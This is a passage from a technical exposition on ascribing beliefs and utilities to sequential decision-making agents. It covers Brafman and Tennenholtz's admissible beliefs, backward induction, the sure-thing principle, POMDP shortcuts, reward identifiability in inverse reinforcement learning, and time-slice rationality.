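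The next-action cut therefore leaves two extra sets at the start, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, which describe agents that would have opened B second. An observer who used the whole-protocol cut but saw only the first move would be left with the same four sets, because the agent might have opened either B or C next. Whether the second move can help the observer narrow down the first belief depends on how beliefs at the two moments are related.

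Lang draws a similar distinction for an agent that knows its surroundings completely but whose goal the observer doesn't know. The observer can test whether the agent's moves begin a plan that was best from the start, or whether each move was best given the moves before it. If the agent's preferences rank every pair of plans, both tests leave the same possible goals. Testing only the last move can rule out fewer goals. In one of Lang's examples, an agent that takes shortest routes to a single destination goes from A to D and then to C. No destination explains both moves, but the last move alone fits an agent heading for C or E, so an observer who used only that move would not notice that the model was wrong.

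### Branches the agent never takes

A protocol includes what the agent would have done if it had learned something else, which the observer may never see. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, give an example where this unseen part is essential. A chief executive can invest 1 in a project and then either pull back or invest 1 more. Investing both times returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, for a net profit or loss of 2. Pulling back loses 1 in either case.

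Suppose the executive makes the first payment but not the second. If the observer treats this sequence as a single choice, no belief can explain it, because not investing would have been better by 1 in both conditions. But the executive may have received good news before the first payment and bad news before the second. In that case, the first payment was worth making because it gave the executive the chance to make the second, even though the executive never did.

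Suppose the executive expects to learn the truth after the first payment, and puts the probability of good conditions at $p$. Investing is then worth

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is at least zero if $p$ is at least $1/3$. When $p$ is exactly $1/3$, two-thirds of executives in this position will end up pulling back. De Oliveira and Lamba show that no larger share is compatible with rational choice. An observer with records from many firms could therefore refute the hypothesis that they all choose rationally, although no single firm's record could.

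Under the general theorem, a sequence of actions has no rational explanation exactly when some rule for changing the agent's actions would improve on that sequence in every state of the world, without making any other sequence worse in any state. The rule can't depend on what the agent will do later, so advising the executive against the first payment also means giving up the branch with both payments, which earns 2 in good conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what it learns, so it doesn't cover agents that can ask questions. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends the theorem to agents whose information depends on their past actions.

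Watching the agent for longer may not reveal the missing branches. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that even unlimited runs of an optimal agent reveal its policy only in the states it visits. The agent could value what happens in other states in almost any way, as long as those values would not give it a reason to go there.

The next-action cut still has this problem, even though the observer needs to see only one move. To say that this move was the best one, the observer also needs values for the moves the agent rejected. These depend on what the agent would have done next, so the observer has to know this or assume that the agent would have continued in the best way.

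### Backward induction

Backward induction finds the best way to continue by starting from the last choice. Suppose the agent with the boxes finds all three locations plausible, and continues to find each one plausible until it opens that box. After two empty boxes it has only one option. After one empty box it has two, and the cheaper box is always the better one to open next. The average remaining cost is 3.5 if A was empty, 2.5 if B was empty and 2 if C was empty. Since the agent has a two-thirds chance of needing to continue after the first box, the average costs of the three first moves are

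$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A first:}\quad & 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}(3.5) = 3.33\\
\text{B first:}\quad & 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(2.5) = 3.67\\
\text{C first:}\quad & 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}(2) = 4.33
\end{aligned}$$

The agent therefore opens A. It has made three comparisons between two boxes and one among three boxes, instead of comparing 24 whole protocols.

Brafman and Tennenholtz say that a protocol has the *backwards-induction property* if, at every local state, it is at least as good as any protocol that differs only at that state. They show that such a protocol is also among the best whole protocols at the start, if the agent keeps every plausible world that its new information allows. In that case, an observer who has checked each action separately doesn't need to check the whole protocol.

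The paper also states a theorem in the other direction, that a protocol which is best at the start remains best afterwards. This is true on every plausible branch for an agent that uses averages, because improving any such branch would improve the overall average. But it can fail for maximin if several protocols tie. Suppose a maximin agent is about to learn which of two worlds it is in. In one world it gets 0 whatever it does, and in the other it can choose between 3 and 5. Every protocol has a worst case of 0, so at the start the agent is indifferent between planning to take 3 and planning to take 5. Once it learns that it is in the better world, the only best choice is 5. To cover maximin, the theorem needs the original protocol to be strictly better than any rival that would act differently on a branch the agent might reach.

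### What has to hold

An observer can replace a problem about a whole episode with problems about single moments only if several conditions hold, and each serves a different purpose.

1. **The action depends only on the local state.** If something else affected the agent's action, it could act differently on two occasions when it had the same information. No single set of plausible worlds would then explain what it does at that local state.

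2. **The agent has perfect recall.** Its local state then contains all its earlier ones, so each local state has only one possible history. Suppose instead that the agent remembers how many boxes it has opened, but not which ones. Its protocol is then just a first, second and third box. Changing only one of these makes it open one box twice and never open another. If failing to find the can is worse than any cost, no single change improves any of the six orders. Even C, B, A passes the test of one change at a time, although it costs 4.67 on average and A, B, C costs 3.33.

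3. **Runs are finite.** Backward induction needs a last choice to start from. Suppose a prize is worth 1 today and gains 1 in value each day until the agent takes it. If the agent can wait for as long as it likes, then whatever day it plans to take the prize, the next day would be better. There is no best protocol for the observer to attribute to it.

4. **The utilities and decision criterion are fixed, and the observer knows them.** Suppose the agent with the boxes finds all three locations plausible and opens A, and the cost of opening C then falls from 3 to 1. It will open C next while still thinking that the can might be in B. An observer who missed the change would wrongly conclude that the agent had ruled B out. The agent must also rank any two ways of continuing the same way before and after it takes a step, or it may abandon a plan without having learned anything that counts against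 it.

5. **The decision criterion satisfies the sure-thing principle.** An option that is best on each of two separate sets of worlds is then best on both together, so the observer can combine the best choices on separate branches into a best protocol.

The sure-thing principle is a substantive restriction. *The Sure Thing* argues that it is not a principle of logic, and that in settings without causal effects it follows from requiring an agent's judgements to be coherent over time. Hurwicz's criterion, which violates it, shows what can go wrong when an agent acts in steps. The table below scores two actions with equal weight on their best and worst outcomes:

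| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Score on {1, 2} | Score on {3, 4} | Score on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | **4** | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | **3.5** |

Suppose the agent finds all four worlds plausible and will learn which half it is in before it acts. It will then prefer $a_1$ whichever half it is in. But at the start it scores the plan of always taking $a_1$ at 2.5, the lowest score of any plan. It scores taking $a_1$ in the first half and $a_2$ in the second at 3. It scores both always taking $a_2$ and taking $a_2$ in the first half and $a_1$ in the second at 3.5.

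Both of the top plans call for $a_2$ in the first half, but the agent will not want to take $a_2$ when it gets there. No protocol can satisfy the agency hypothesis both at the start and after the agent has learned which half it is in. If the agent reconsiders at each step, it takes $a_1$ in both halves. An observer who used the whole-protocol cut would then wrongly conclude that the agent had not found all four worlds plausible.

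### When information has value

The next-action cut can also go wrong for an agent that satisfies the sure-thing principle. Suppose one of two doors has a prize of 10 behind it and the other has nothing. The agent can first ask which door has the prize, at a cost of 1, or commit to choosing without asking. It then opens a door.

| First move | Agent knows it is the left door | Agent knows it is the right door | Agent finds both plausible |
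|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | **10** | **10** | 5 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 | **9** |

The last column gives averages. Asking is also better under maximin when both doors are plausible, because the worst case is 9 after asking and 0 after committing.

The whole-protocol cut can explain why an agent would ask before opening a door, because it compares complete plans. Opening the left door without asking yields 10 or 0, depending on the world, opening the right door yields 0 or 10, and asking first yields 9 in either world. Asking is best only if the agent finds both doors plausible, so an observer who sees it ask can infer that it does. An observer who uses only the value of each first move in each known world can't make this inference. Committing is worth 10 in both worlds and asking is worth 9, so no belief could explain why the agent asks, and the observer might conclude that it is irrational or enjoys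 asking questions.

Committing is better in each known world but worse when the agent is unsure. This seems to violate the sure-thing principle only because "commit" refers to two different actions, opening the left door when the agent knows the prize is there and opening the right door when it knows the prize is there instead. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is cannot do both. Brafman and Tennenholtz make the same qualification in a footnote to their 1997 paper. They consider the principle essential when actions have fixed effects and the agent is unsure only about the state of the world, but not when an "action" is a plan with several steps, during which the agent's information can change.

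People who design planning programs face the same problem. A shortcut known as QMDP, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, values an action $a$ by averaging its value over the states $s$ that the agent considers possible:

$$Q(b,a) \approx \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value action $a$ would have if the agent knew the state. As *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains, this shortcut amounts to assuming that the agent will know the state from the next step onwards, so it ignores the value of gathering information. In the two-door example above, the shortcut gives committing a value of 10 and asking a value of 9, so a program that uses it never asks.

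*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) criticises the shortcut using the tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. It argues that programs using the shortcut will never listen, but this depends on the available moves. In the version in *Convex Is Back* (2025), the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, $-100$ for opening the tiger's door and $-1$ for listening. In a single round where either door is equally likely to be safe, opening a door immediately is worth $-45$ on average, while the shortcut values listening at $-1 + 10 = 9$, so the program listens. It would do so even if listening gave no information, because it assumes that it will know where the tiger is at the next step anyway. If it could also wait without a penalty, it would value waiting at 10 and never listen.

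### A utility for each state

An observer can avoid comparing whole protocols by including the value of the future in the utility of the next state. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved in 1995 that this works if beliefs can explain the agent's protocol at the start and at every later revision state, meaning a state where the agent's information has ruled out everything it thought plausible. The observer can then ascribe beliefs at every local state, and a *local utility function* over states, under which each observed action has the best immediate outcome.

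One way to construct such a function is to give each state the utility of the run that the agent's protocol will produce from there, including any costs it has already paid. For the agent that finds all three boxes plausible and always opens the cheapest one left, the states after its first move have these utilities:

| First box | Can in A | Can in B | Can in C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-1$ | $-3$ | $-6$ | **$-3.33$** |
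| B | $-3$ | $-2$ | $-6$ | $-3.67$ |
| C | $-4$ | $-6$ | $-3$ | $-4.33$ |

The observer can now treat the first move as a single choice among three rows. The method also works for the agent with the two doors. If the agent would open the left door after committing, then committing is worth 10 or 0, depending on the world, and asking is worth 9 in both.

An observer learns very little from the mere existence of a local utility function. The observer can construct one by assigning a utility of 1 to every state that the agent's observed actions lead to, and 0 to every other state. Each observed action then has the best possible immediate outcome in every world, whatever the agent believes. This works even for an agent that keeps reopening an empty box. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses nearly the same construction,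 with a reward of 1 for whatever action the agent takes. A local utility function is informative only if the observer derives it from something already known, such as the cost of opening each box.

#### Using it in new circumstances

Even a well-founded local utility function can give the wrong prediction when circumstances change, because it includes what the agent was going to do next. Suppose the cost of opening A rises from 1 to 1.5. The observer updates the cost of opening A first but keeps the old values for everything after the first move. Opening A first now seems to cost 3.83 on average, and opening B first still seems to cost 3.67, so the observer predicts that the agent will switch to B.

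But an agent that opens B first will often have to open A next, which now costs more too. The true average cost of starting with B is 4, so the agent still opens A first. An observer who kept the box costs and the agent's beliefs, and solved the problem again, would predict this correctly.

New sources of information cause the same problem. Suppose the agent with the two doors used to ask because committing was worth only 5 on average. Someone then puts up a sign that will show the agent the correct door after it commits. Committing is now worth 10, so the agent stops asking. The old local utilities still rank asking higher, because they are based on the assumption that an agent that commits will open the left door whatever the sign shows.

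Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study a closely related score called the *optimal advantage*, which is the value of taking an action and then continuing in the best way, minus the value of the best action available. For the agent with three plausible boxes, it is 0 for opening A first, $-0.33$ for B and $-1$ for C. Knox and colleagues argue that people use something like this when they compare short stretches of behaviour. In their example, two paths each take two steps with a reward of $-1$ per step, but only one is on the best route to the goal. Most people would presumably prefer that path, even though the total rewards so far are equal.

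An agent that always takes the action with the highest advantage will behave optimally in the original environment. Knox and colleagues prove that the agent still behaves optimally if someone mistakes the exact advantages for rewards and has it maximise their total. The best action in each state scores 0 and no action scores higher, so the agent can never gain by accepting a lower score now for a higher one later. The mistake may therefore have no effect on behaviour as long as the environment stays the same. They mention better performance in changed environments as one reason to learn the reward itself.

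Even an observer who infers ordinary rewards, which the agent adds up over time, may be unable to carry them over to a new environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* considers rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to, in a case where some actions start to have different effects. For any values one might choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces those values and still fits the original behaviour just as well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, however slightly two environments differ, reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one can be as far apart as possible in the other. In all but trivial environments, the same holds if the agent starts to discount the future by a different amount. These worst-case results rule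 out a guarantee that inferred rewards will carry over, but they don't show that a sensible guess about the agent's rewards will usually be wrong.

Evidence from several environments can help in inferring rewards that carry over to new ones. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which rewards inferred from at least two experts carry over to any environment. These include that actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments where the experts were observed. For a single expert, it gives conditions under which the rewards carry over to small changes in the environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward in every environment considered. To infer such a reward,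 it requires the inferred reward to depend only on the current state.

Like a disentangled reward, Brafman and Tennenholtz's local utility depends only on the state. But a disentangled reward covers one step, so the agent has to plan ahead to maximise the total. The local utility already includes the result of that planning, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. This makes the local utility convenient for explaining past behaviour but risky to use elsewhere.

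### When beliefs and preferences can both vary

Suppose that an observer drops the requirement of fixed utilities and chooses new beliefs and new preferences for the agent at every moment. Every sequence of actions then has an explanation. At each local state $l$, let $B(l)$ be any non-empty set of possible worlds, and let the agent's utility at that moment be

$$u_l(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if run } r \text{ begins with the action the agent takes at } l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

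The agent's action is now best in every world, under maximin, averages or any other reasonable criterion. The observer has learned nothing about the agent's beliefs, because any other choice of $B(l)$ would have worked just as well. The observer also cannot predict the agent's next action, because its next preferences could be anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the preferences stay fixed, as long as the observer doesn't know how the agent turns preferences into actions. They assume an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation cannot help. Any reward function is compatible with this behaviour, given a suitable account of how the agent plans. For example, an agent that is good at getting what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it.

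Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either, because one of the simplest is the empty explanation that the agent greedily seeks a reward for doing whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about the agent's rationality or goals that they cannot get from observation alone.

Fixing the utilities and decision criterion does rule out some behaviour. In another example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a firm chooses between two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can wait before choosing, but this multiplies its payoff by $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. If it chooses at random straight away, it gets 4 on average. If it waits, it gets at most $5\delta$. Waiting is therefore irrational whenever $\delta$ is below 0.8, whatever the firm believes or expects to learn. If $\delta$ is 0.8 or more, waiting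 is rational for a firm that thinks the technologies are equally likely to be right and expects to find out which one is.

In the box example, knowing the agent's utilities rules out much less. Whichever unopened box the agent chooses, the observer can explain the choice by saying the agent was sure the can was there. All 24 protocols that never reopen a box can therefore be explained, and seeing the agent open A doesn't help the observer predict whether it will open B or C next.

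Assuming that the agent uses Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, may not narrow down what it could believe. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) studies a model of agents who learn from shared information. It finds that a finite record of choices can refute the model but cannot test the assumption of Bayesian updating, because any beliefs that explain the choices could have come from such updating on some sequence of signals. An observer who doesn't know what the agent has learned can therefore always suppose that it received signals that account for its change of mind. In the example with the boxes, the observer does know what the agent has learned, but still needs a rule for how this changes its beliefs.

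## Making the separate answers describe one agent

For the agent that opens A and then C, the next-action cut left four possible starting beliefs, {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, each paired with {C} after the agent opens the first box. Some of these pairs are odd, since an agent that started with {A, B, C} would have to rule out B just because the can wasn't in A. Brafman and Tennenholtz exclude such pairs with a condition relating an agent's beliefs at successive moments.

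### Admissible beliefs

Under this condition, an agent that learns something goes on finding plausible exactly those worlds that it found plausible before and that its new information allows. To state this formally, let $l'$ be a local state that can follow $l$, and let $N(B(l))$ be the set of worlds that the agent's next action leads to from the worlds in $B(l)$. The agent's beliefs are *admissible* if

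$$B(l') = N(B(l)) \cap PW(l')$$

whenever the right-hand side is not empty. If it is empty, the agent's information has ruled out everything the agent found plausible. In that case $l'$ is a *revision state*, and $B(l')$ can be any non-empty subset of $PW(l')$.

The table below applies the condition to the four candidates:

| Beliefs at the start | What remains after A is empty | Next box | Fits opening C? |
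|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | Nothing (revision state) | Depends on the new beliefs | Yes, if they are {C} |
| {A, B} | {B} | B | No |
| {A, C} | {C} | C | Yes |
| {A, B, C} | {B, C} | B | No |

Only {A} and {A, C} remain. The agent's second move has changed what the observer ascribes to it before its first move. The most general explanation was {A, B, C} after one move and is {A, C} after two. The whole-protocol cut left the same two sets.

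The two remaining candidates describe different agents. An agent that started with {A, C} opens C second because of its starting belief. An agent that started with {A} was sure of A and was wrong, so the observer has to choose a new belief for it. The beliefs {B} and {B, C} would have been just as admissible as {C}, so the starting belief {A} doesn't explain why the agent went to C rather than B.

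The condition also stops the agent from adding worlds. If it starts with {A, C} and finds A empty, it cannot add B, although B is still possible. A person might well do so, since one wrong guess can make them less sure of the rest. Brafman and Tennenholtz compare admissibility to conditioning in probability theory, where a possibility with probability zero stays at zero until something with probability zero happens. Of the $7 \times 3 = 21$ ways to combine a belief at the start with a belief after A is found empty, 9 are admissible.

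### One ranking behind all the beliefs

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that admissible beliefs have a simple form. If the agent has perfect recall, its beliefs are admissible exactly when they come from a single ranking of the possible initial worlds, with ties allowed. At each local state, the agent finds plausible those worlds, among the ones its information leaves open, that began in the best-ranked initial worlds:

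$$B(l) = \{w \in PW(l) : \text{the initial world of } w \text{ is ranked most plausible}\}.$$

Unlike the relations behind the BEL axioms, which can leave some worlds uncompared, this ranking gives every initial world a place.

The agent that started with {A, C} ranks A and C equally at the top and B below them, so at the start it finds both A and C plausible. When A is empty, C is the best-ranked location left, and when C is empty too, only B remains. The agent that started with {A} ranks A first, then C, then B.

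The paper omits the proof, but it is not hard to reconstruct. With perfect recall, the set of initial worlds that could have led to the agent's present state never grows. Suppose first that the beliefs come from a ranking. If some of the best-ranked worlds survive a new piece of information, they are still the best-ranked of the remaining worlds, as admissibility requires.

Suppose the beliefs are admissible. The observer can build a ranking by giving rank 0 to the worlds that are plausible at the start. On each branch, worlds that first become plausible at the next revision state get rank 1, those at the one after that get rank 2, and so on. Worlds that never become plausible come last. Because the agent never drops a plausible world until its information rules that world out, each world gets only one rank, and at any local state the plausible worlds have a lower rank than the other possible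 ones.

There are 13 ways to rank three worlds. The table below shows the search order that each ranking produces for the agent that minimises average cost. "AC > B" means that A and C are tied and both are more plausible than B.

| Search order | Rankings that produce it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC; AB > C; A > BC; A > B > C |
| A, C, B | AC > B; A > C > B |
| B, A, C | B > AC; B > A > C |
| B, C, A | BC > A; B > C > A |
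| C, A, B | C > AB; C > A > B |
| C, B, A | C > B > A |

Every order of opening the three boxes once each appears in the table, so admissibility allows them all. It only limits the beliefs that the observer can use to explain each order.

A similar theorem holds for the AGM postulates, researchers' standard rules for how beliefs should change, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. As *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) sets out, a method of revising beliefs satisfies the postulates exactly when, for each set of beliefs, some ranking of worlds determines the result. Each set of beliefs can have its own ranking, so an agent could re-rank the worlds after every surprise. Brafman and Tennenholtz's agent keeps one ranking for the whole episode. Perfect recall makes this extra requirement easy to satisfy, because beliefs can form a cycle like the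 walker's only if possibilities that were ruled out come back, and with perfect recall that never happens within an episode.

The theorem fails without perfect recall. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which a coin toss sends a traveller to Shangri La either through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the guardians replace the memory of the journey on arrival with a memory of the mountains, so the traveller's local state on arrival is the same either way. The traveller knows the route while on it, and admissibility would require the traveller to keep believing the truth about it after arriving. But beliefs depend only on the local state, so no belief assignment can meet this requirement for both routes. A ranking avoids this problem, because if the routes are tied, the traveller finds both plausible on arrival. Hedden thinks this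 is the right response, and that the traveller's confidence in having crossed the mountains should fall to 50%.

### The reduction theorem

Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude in the 1995 paper that admissibility is "almost free". The main result assumes perfect recall, the sure-thing principle, finite runs and a finite number of local states. Under these assumptions, an observer needs to solve static problems only at the initial state and at each later revision state. If the observer can find beliefs that explain the agent's protocol at those states, then admissible beliefs can explain it at every local state.

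The paper omits this proof too. The natural argument starts with beliefs that make the agent's whole protocol best at the start. The observer carries these beliefs forward, removing worlds as the agent's information rules them out. If a protocol that is best at the start stays best, the remaining beliefs will explain every action until the agent reaches a revision state. There the observer ascribes new beliefs, as the theorem assumes is possible, and carries them forward in the same way. The resulting beliefs are admissible by construction.

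For the search order A, C, B, the observer can solve one static problem at the start and get the answer {A, C}. This implies the belief {C} once A turns out to be empty. The only revision state is the one where A and C are both empty, and by then B is the only possible location.

The theorem also covers agents whose real beliefs are not admissible. If the agent found all three boxes plausible, opened A, and then had a sudden hunch about C, the observer will say that it started with {A, C}. This is wrong about what the agent believed, but it fits everything the agent did. Brafman and Tennenholtz see this as a strength, because an observer can use admissible beliefs to model a large class of agents without knowing how they change their minds.

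### Where the argument breaks

The argument depends on the claim that a protocol that is best at the start stays best. For maximin, this can fail when protocols tie, and the reduction theorem then fails too. Suppose the maximin agent that gets 0 in one world, and can choose between 3 and 5 in the other, follows a protocol of taking 3. At the start, the observer can explain this by saying that the agent finds both worlds plausible. There are then no revision states, and the theorem's conditions hold. But once the agent knows it is in the better world, no belief can explain why it takes 3.

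The weak point is Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition of the sure-thing principle, under which improving one part of a plan makes the whole plan at least as good, but not necessarily better. Huntley and Troffaes (2012) give a similar example in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*. They call a rule of choice *subtree perfect* if it gives the same solution to each part of a decision problem whether one solves that part alone or as part of the whole, which maximin does not always do.

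Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018) show in *Risk averse stochastic programming* that every plan that is best at the start stays best if the agent's preferences are strictly monotone and recursive. Strictly monotone means that a plan always gets better if it does better in some case and worse in none. Recursive means that the agent can value a plan by first valuing what follows each piece of news and then combining the results. Averaging over the plausible worlds meets both requirements if every world has some weight. Maximin is recursive but not strictly monotone, so when plans tie, one that is best at the start may not stay best.

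Pichler and colleagues report that, within a broad class of cautious criteria that depend only on how likely each outcome is, only the average and the worst case are recursive. Averaging the worst half of the outcomes, a compromise between the two, is not recursive. Suppose that one option yields 1, 1, 5 and 5 in four equally likely worlds, and another yields 0, 9, 4 and 9. Over all four worlds, the worst halves average 1 and 2, so the agent prefers the second option. But if it learns whether it is in the first two worlds or the last two, it prefers the first option either way, because it then compares 1 with 0 or 5 with 4.

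Ties are less of a problem when making a plan than when explaining one. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) shows that working backwards from the last choice finds a best strategy under a pessimistic criterion related to maximin. A planner can use that strategy and ignore the others that tie with it at the start, but an observer has to explain whichever strategy the agent follows.

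#### After a surprise

Brafman and Tennenholtz state that a protocol that is best at the start is still best "at all the following states". This cannot include revision states, even for an agent that uses averages. An agent that is sure the can is in box A expects to open only one box, whether its protocol searches in the order A, B, C or A, C, B, so both orders are best at the start. If A turns out to be empty and the agent then becomes sure the can is in B, only the order A, B, C is still best.

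Huntley and Troffaes find the same gap in expected utility theory. In one of their examples, two strategies have the same expected utility, 1.2, because they differ only after an event with probability zero. If that event happens anyway, one strategy is worth 1.2 and the other 1.

This is why the reduction theorem must assume that the observer can explain the protocol at each revision state. Suppose the agent opens A, finds it empty, opens A again, and only then tries the other boxes. At the start, this protocol is best for an agent that is sure A holds what it wants, because it expects never to open A a second time. After A turns out to be empty, no belief can explain opening it again.

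#### Costs the agent doesn't know about

The argument also requires the agent to value the rest of a run consistently as time passes. Brafman and Tennenholtz mention that related runs should have similar utilities, but don't say how. If the agent uses averages, it is enough that costs add up along the run. Under maximin, it may not be. Suppose an agent has paid 10 in world 1 and nothing in world 2, and cannot tell which world it is in. It has two ways to continue. The first costs 1 in world 1 and 5 in world 2, and the second costs 3 in both. Over the whole run, the worst cases are 11 and 13, so at the start the agent plans to take the first. If it now counts only the costs still to come, the worst cases are 5 and 3, so it switches to the second without having learned anything. The agent with the boxes avoids this problem because it always knows what it has paid.

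### An algorithm for finding the beliefs

Brafman and Tennenholtz also give a procedure for finding the most general admissible beliefs. It needs the agent's action at every local state that its protocol can reach, and a method for solving the static problem at any one of them. It works as follows:

1. Let $b$ be the set of all worlds that are possible at the start.
2. If $b$ is empty, stop, because no admissible beliefs explain the protocol.
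3. Shrink $b$ to its largest subset that explains what the agent does at the start.
4. Carry $b$ forward. At each later local state $l$ that some world in $b$ can lead to, let $B(l)$ be the part of $b$ that is still possible.
5. If some $B(l)$ doesn't explain the agent's action at $l$, find its largest subset that does. Remove from $b$ the worlds that are in $B(l)$ but not in this subset, and go back to step 2.
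6. Otherwise, keep these beliefs. Treat each remaining revision state as a new start and repeat.

Suppose the agent searches in the order A, C, B, and the procedure tests one action at a time, starting with $b$ = {A, B, C}. This set explains why the agent opens A, so step 3 does not change it. Carrying the set forward after the agent finds A empty gives {B, C}, but an agent with those beliefs would open B next. The largest subset of {B, C} that explains opening C is {C}, so the procedure removes B from $b$, leaving {A, C}.

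The procedure then tries again with {A, C}, which explains opening A. Carrying this belief forward gives {C}, which explains opening C, so the procedure keeps both beliefs. If C is also empty, nothing in $b$ remains, so the procedure starts again from that point with {B}. The final ranking is AC > B.

B can never return to $b$, but it doesn't need to, because every belief that explains opening C after finding A empty is a subset of the largest such belief, {C}. If an agent with admissible beliefs had found B plausible at the start, it would still find B plausible at this point and so could not have opened C.

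Step 5 checks every local state, so the procedure doesn't rely on the claim that the best protocol stays best. For the maximin agent that takes 3 when it could take 5, the procedure removes the better world from $b$, starts again at the revision state this creates, finds no belief that works there, and stops. It correctly reports that no explanation exists, although the reduction theorem implies that one does.

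The procedure requires a single largest explanation at each local state, which choosing by average value doesn't guarantee. When the agent that chooses chocolate this way eats a bar that could be Swiss, American or French, {Swiss, American} and {Swiss, French} are both largest explanations. Suppose the agent can also win a small prize for correctly guessing where the bar was from, whether or not it eats the bar. After eating it, the agent learns that the bar wasn'tSwiss and guesses that it was French.

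The most general admissible explanation is that the agent started with {Swiss, French}. But if step 3 returns {Swiss, American}, step 5 will remove American, and the procedure will settle on {Swiss} at the start and {French} after the surprise. This also explains the agent's actions, but it attributes more certainty to the agent than necessary.

#### What it costs

Let $i$ be the number of possible initial worlds, $m$ the number of local states that the protocol can reach, and $c$ the cost of solving the static problem at one of them. Brafman and Tennenholtz put the total cost at

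$$O(i^2 \cdot m \cdot c).$$

One pass over the local states takes at most $m \cdot c$ computation. Each failed pass removes at least one world from $b$, so there are at most $i$ passes from any one starting point. There are also at most $i$ starting points, because at each one at least one initial world becomes plausible for the first time. The box example has three initial worlds and three local states at which the agent has to act, so the procedure solves at most $3^2 \times 3 = 27$ static problems. It actually solves five: two on each of the first two passes and one at the revision state.

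Making the separate answers consistent therefore takes little computation compared with finding them, and most of the computation may be in $c$. An observer who solves a static problem by trying every set of worlds has seven candidates when there are three worlds, but more than a million when there are 20. The number of worlds can also grow quickly, since 20 independent yes-or-no facts about the environment give more than a million initial worlds.

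### Whether rationality requires coherence over time

An observer could assume admissible beliefs with more confidence if every rational agent had to have them. Bayesian philosophers usually come close to requiring this, because they accept *conditionalization*, the rule that after learning $E$, an agent's probability for $H$ should equal its earlier probability for $H$ given $E$. Hedden's time-slice rationality rejects this rule and every other basic requirement that links an agent's attitudes at different times. On this view, what an agent ought to believe at one moment never depends directly on what it believes at another, just as it never depends directly on what somebody else believes.

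Hedden compares a physicist called Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without new evidence, with a conference at which each physicist favours a different one. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same. If that is right, the comparison doesn't show that people have to agree with their past selves any more than with their colleagues.

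In one of Hedden's arguments, a machine scans a traveller, vaporises her, and creates two duplicates in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the traveller. If a duplicate then learns something new, we can work out what she ought to believe without settling that question. But conditionalization ties her beliefs to the traveller's only if they are the same person. Hedden also argues that rational belief depends on one's present state of mind. Someone who has forgotten what they had for breakfast should become less sure what it was, even though they have learned nothing relevant.

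#### The argument from betting

The best-known defence of conditionalization is that anyone who breaks the rule can lose money for certain. In Hedden's version, an agent thinks that $E$ has a 50% chance of being true and that $H$ has a 75% chance if $E$ is true. But if it learns $E$, it will put the chance of $H$ at only 65%. A bookie offers two bets at the start, and a third if the agent learns $E$:

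| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ and $H$ | $25 | $5 | −$35 | **−$5** |
| $E$ but not $H$ | −$75 | $5 | $65 | **−$5** |
| Not $E$ | $0 | −$5 | Not offered | **−$5** |

Each bet seems fair to the agent at the time, so a payment of one cent is enough to make it accept. It then loses almost $5 whatever happens.

Hedden replies that the argument assumes its conclusion. Two people can each act rationally and still get a result they both dislike, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent's selves before and after learning $E$ are in the same position, because they disagree about which bets are good. Someone who already thinks an agent must coordinate with its later self will call the loss irrational, but Hedden considers it merely bad luck.

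#### Coherence as a by-product

Hedden still has to explain what is wrong with Frank. The proposed answer is that a body of evidence supports only one rational state of belief. There is then a single correct starting probability function $P$, and an agent whose total evidence is $E_1$ should believe each $H$ to degree $P(H \mid E_1)$. This rule refers only to the present. But if the agent later learns $E_2$ and forgets nothing, its new probability should be

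$$P(H \mid E_1 \wedge E_2) = P_1(H \mid E_2), \quad \text{where } P_1(H) = P(H \mid E_1),$$

which is what conditionalization requires.

The ranking theorem has the same structure, with a ranking in place of $P$ and perfect recall in place of evidence that only grows. An agent that consults the same ranking at every moment will have admissible beliefs without referring to its earlier ones. The main difference is that Hedden takes rationality to fix the starting point, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer can use any ranking that fits the agent's behaviour.

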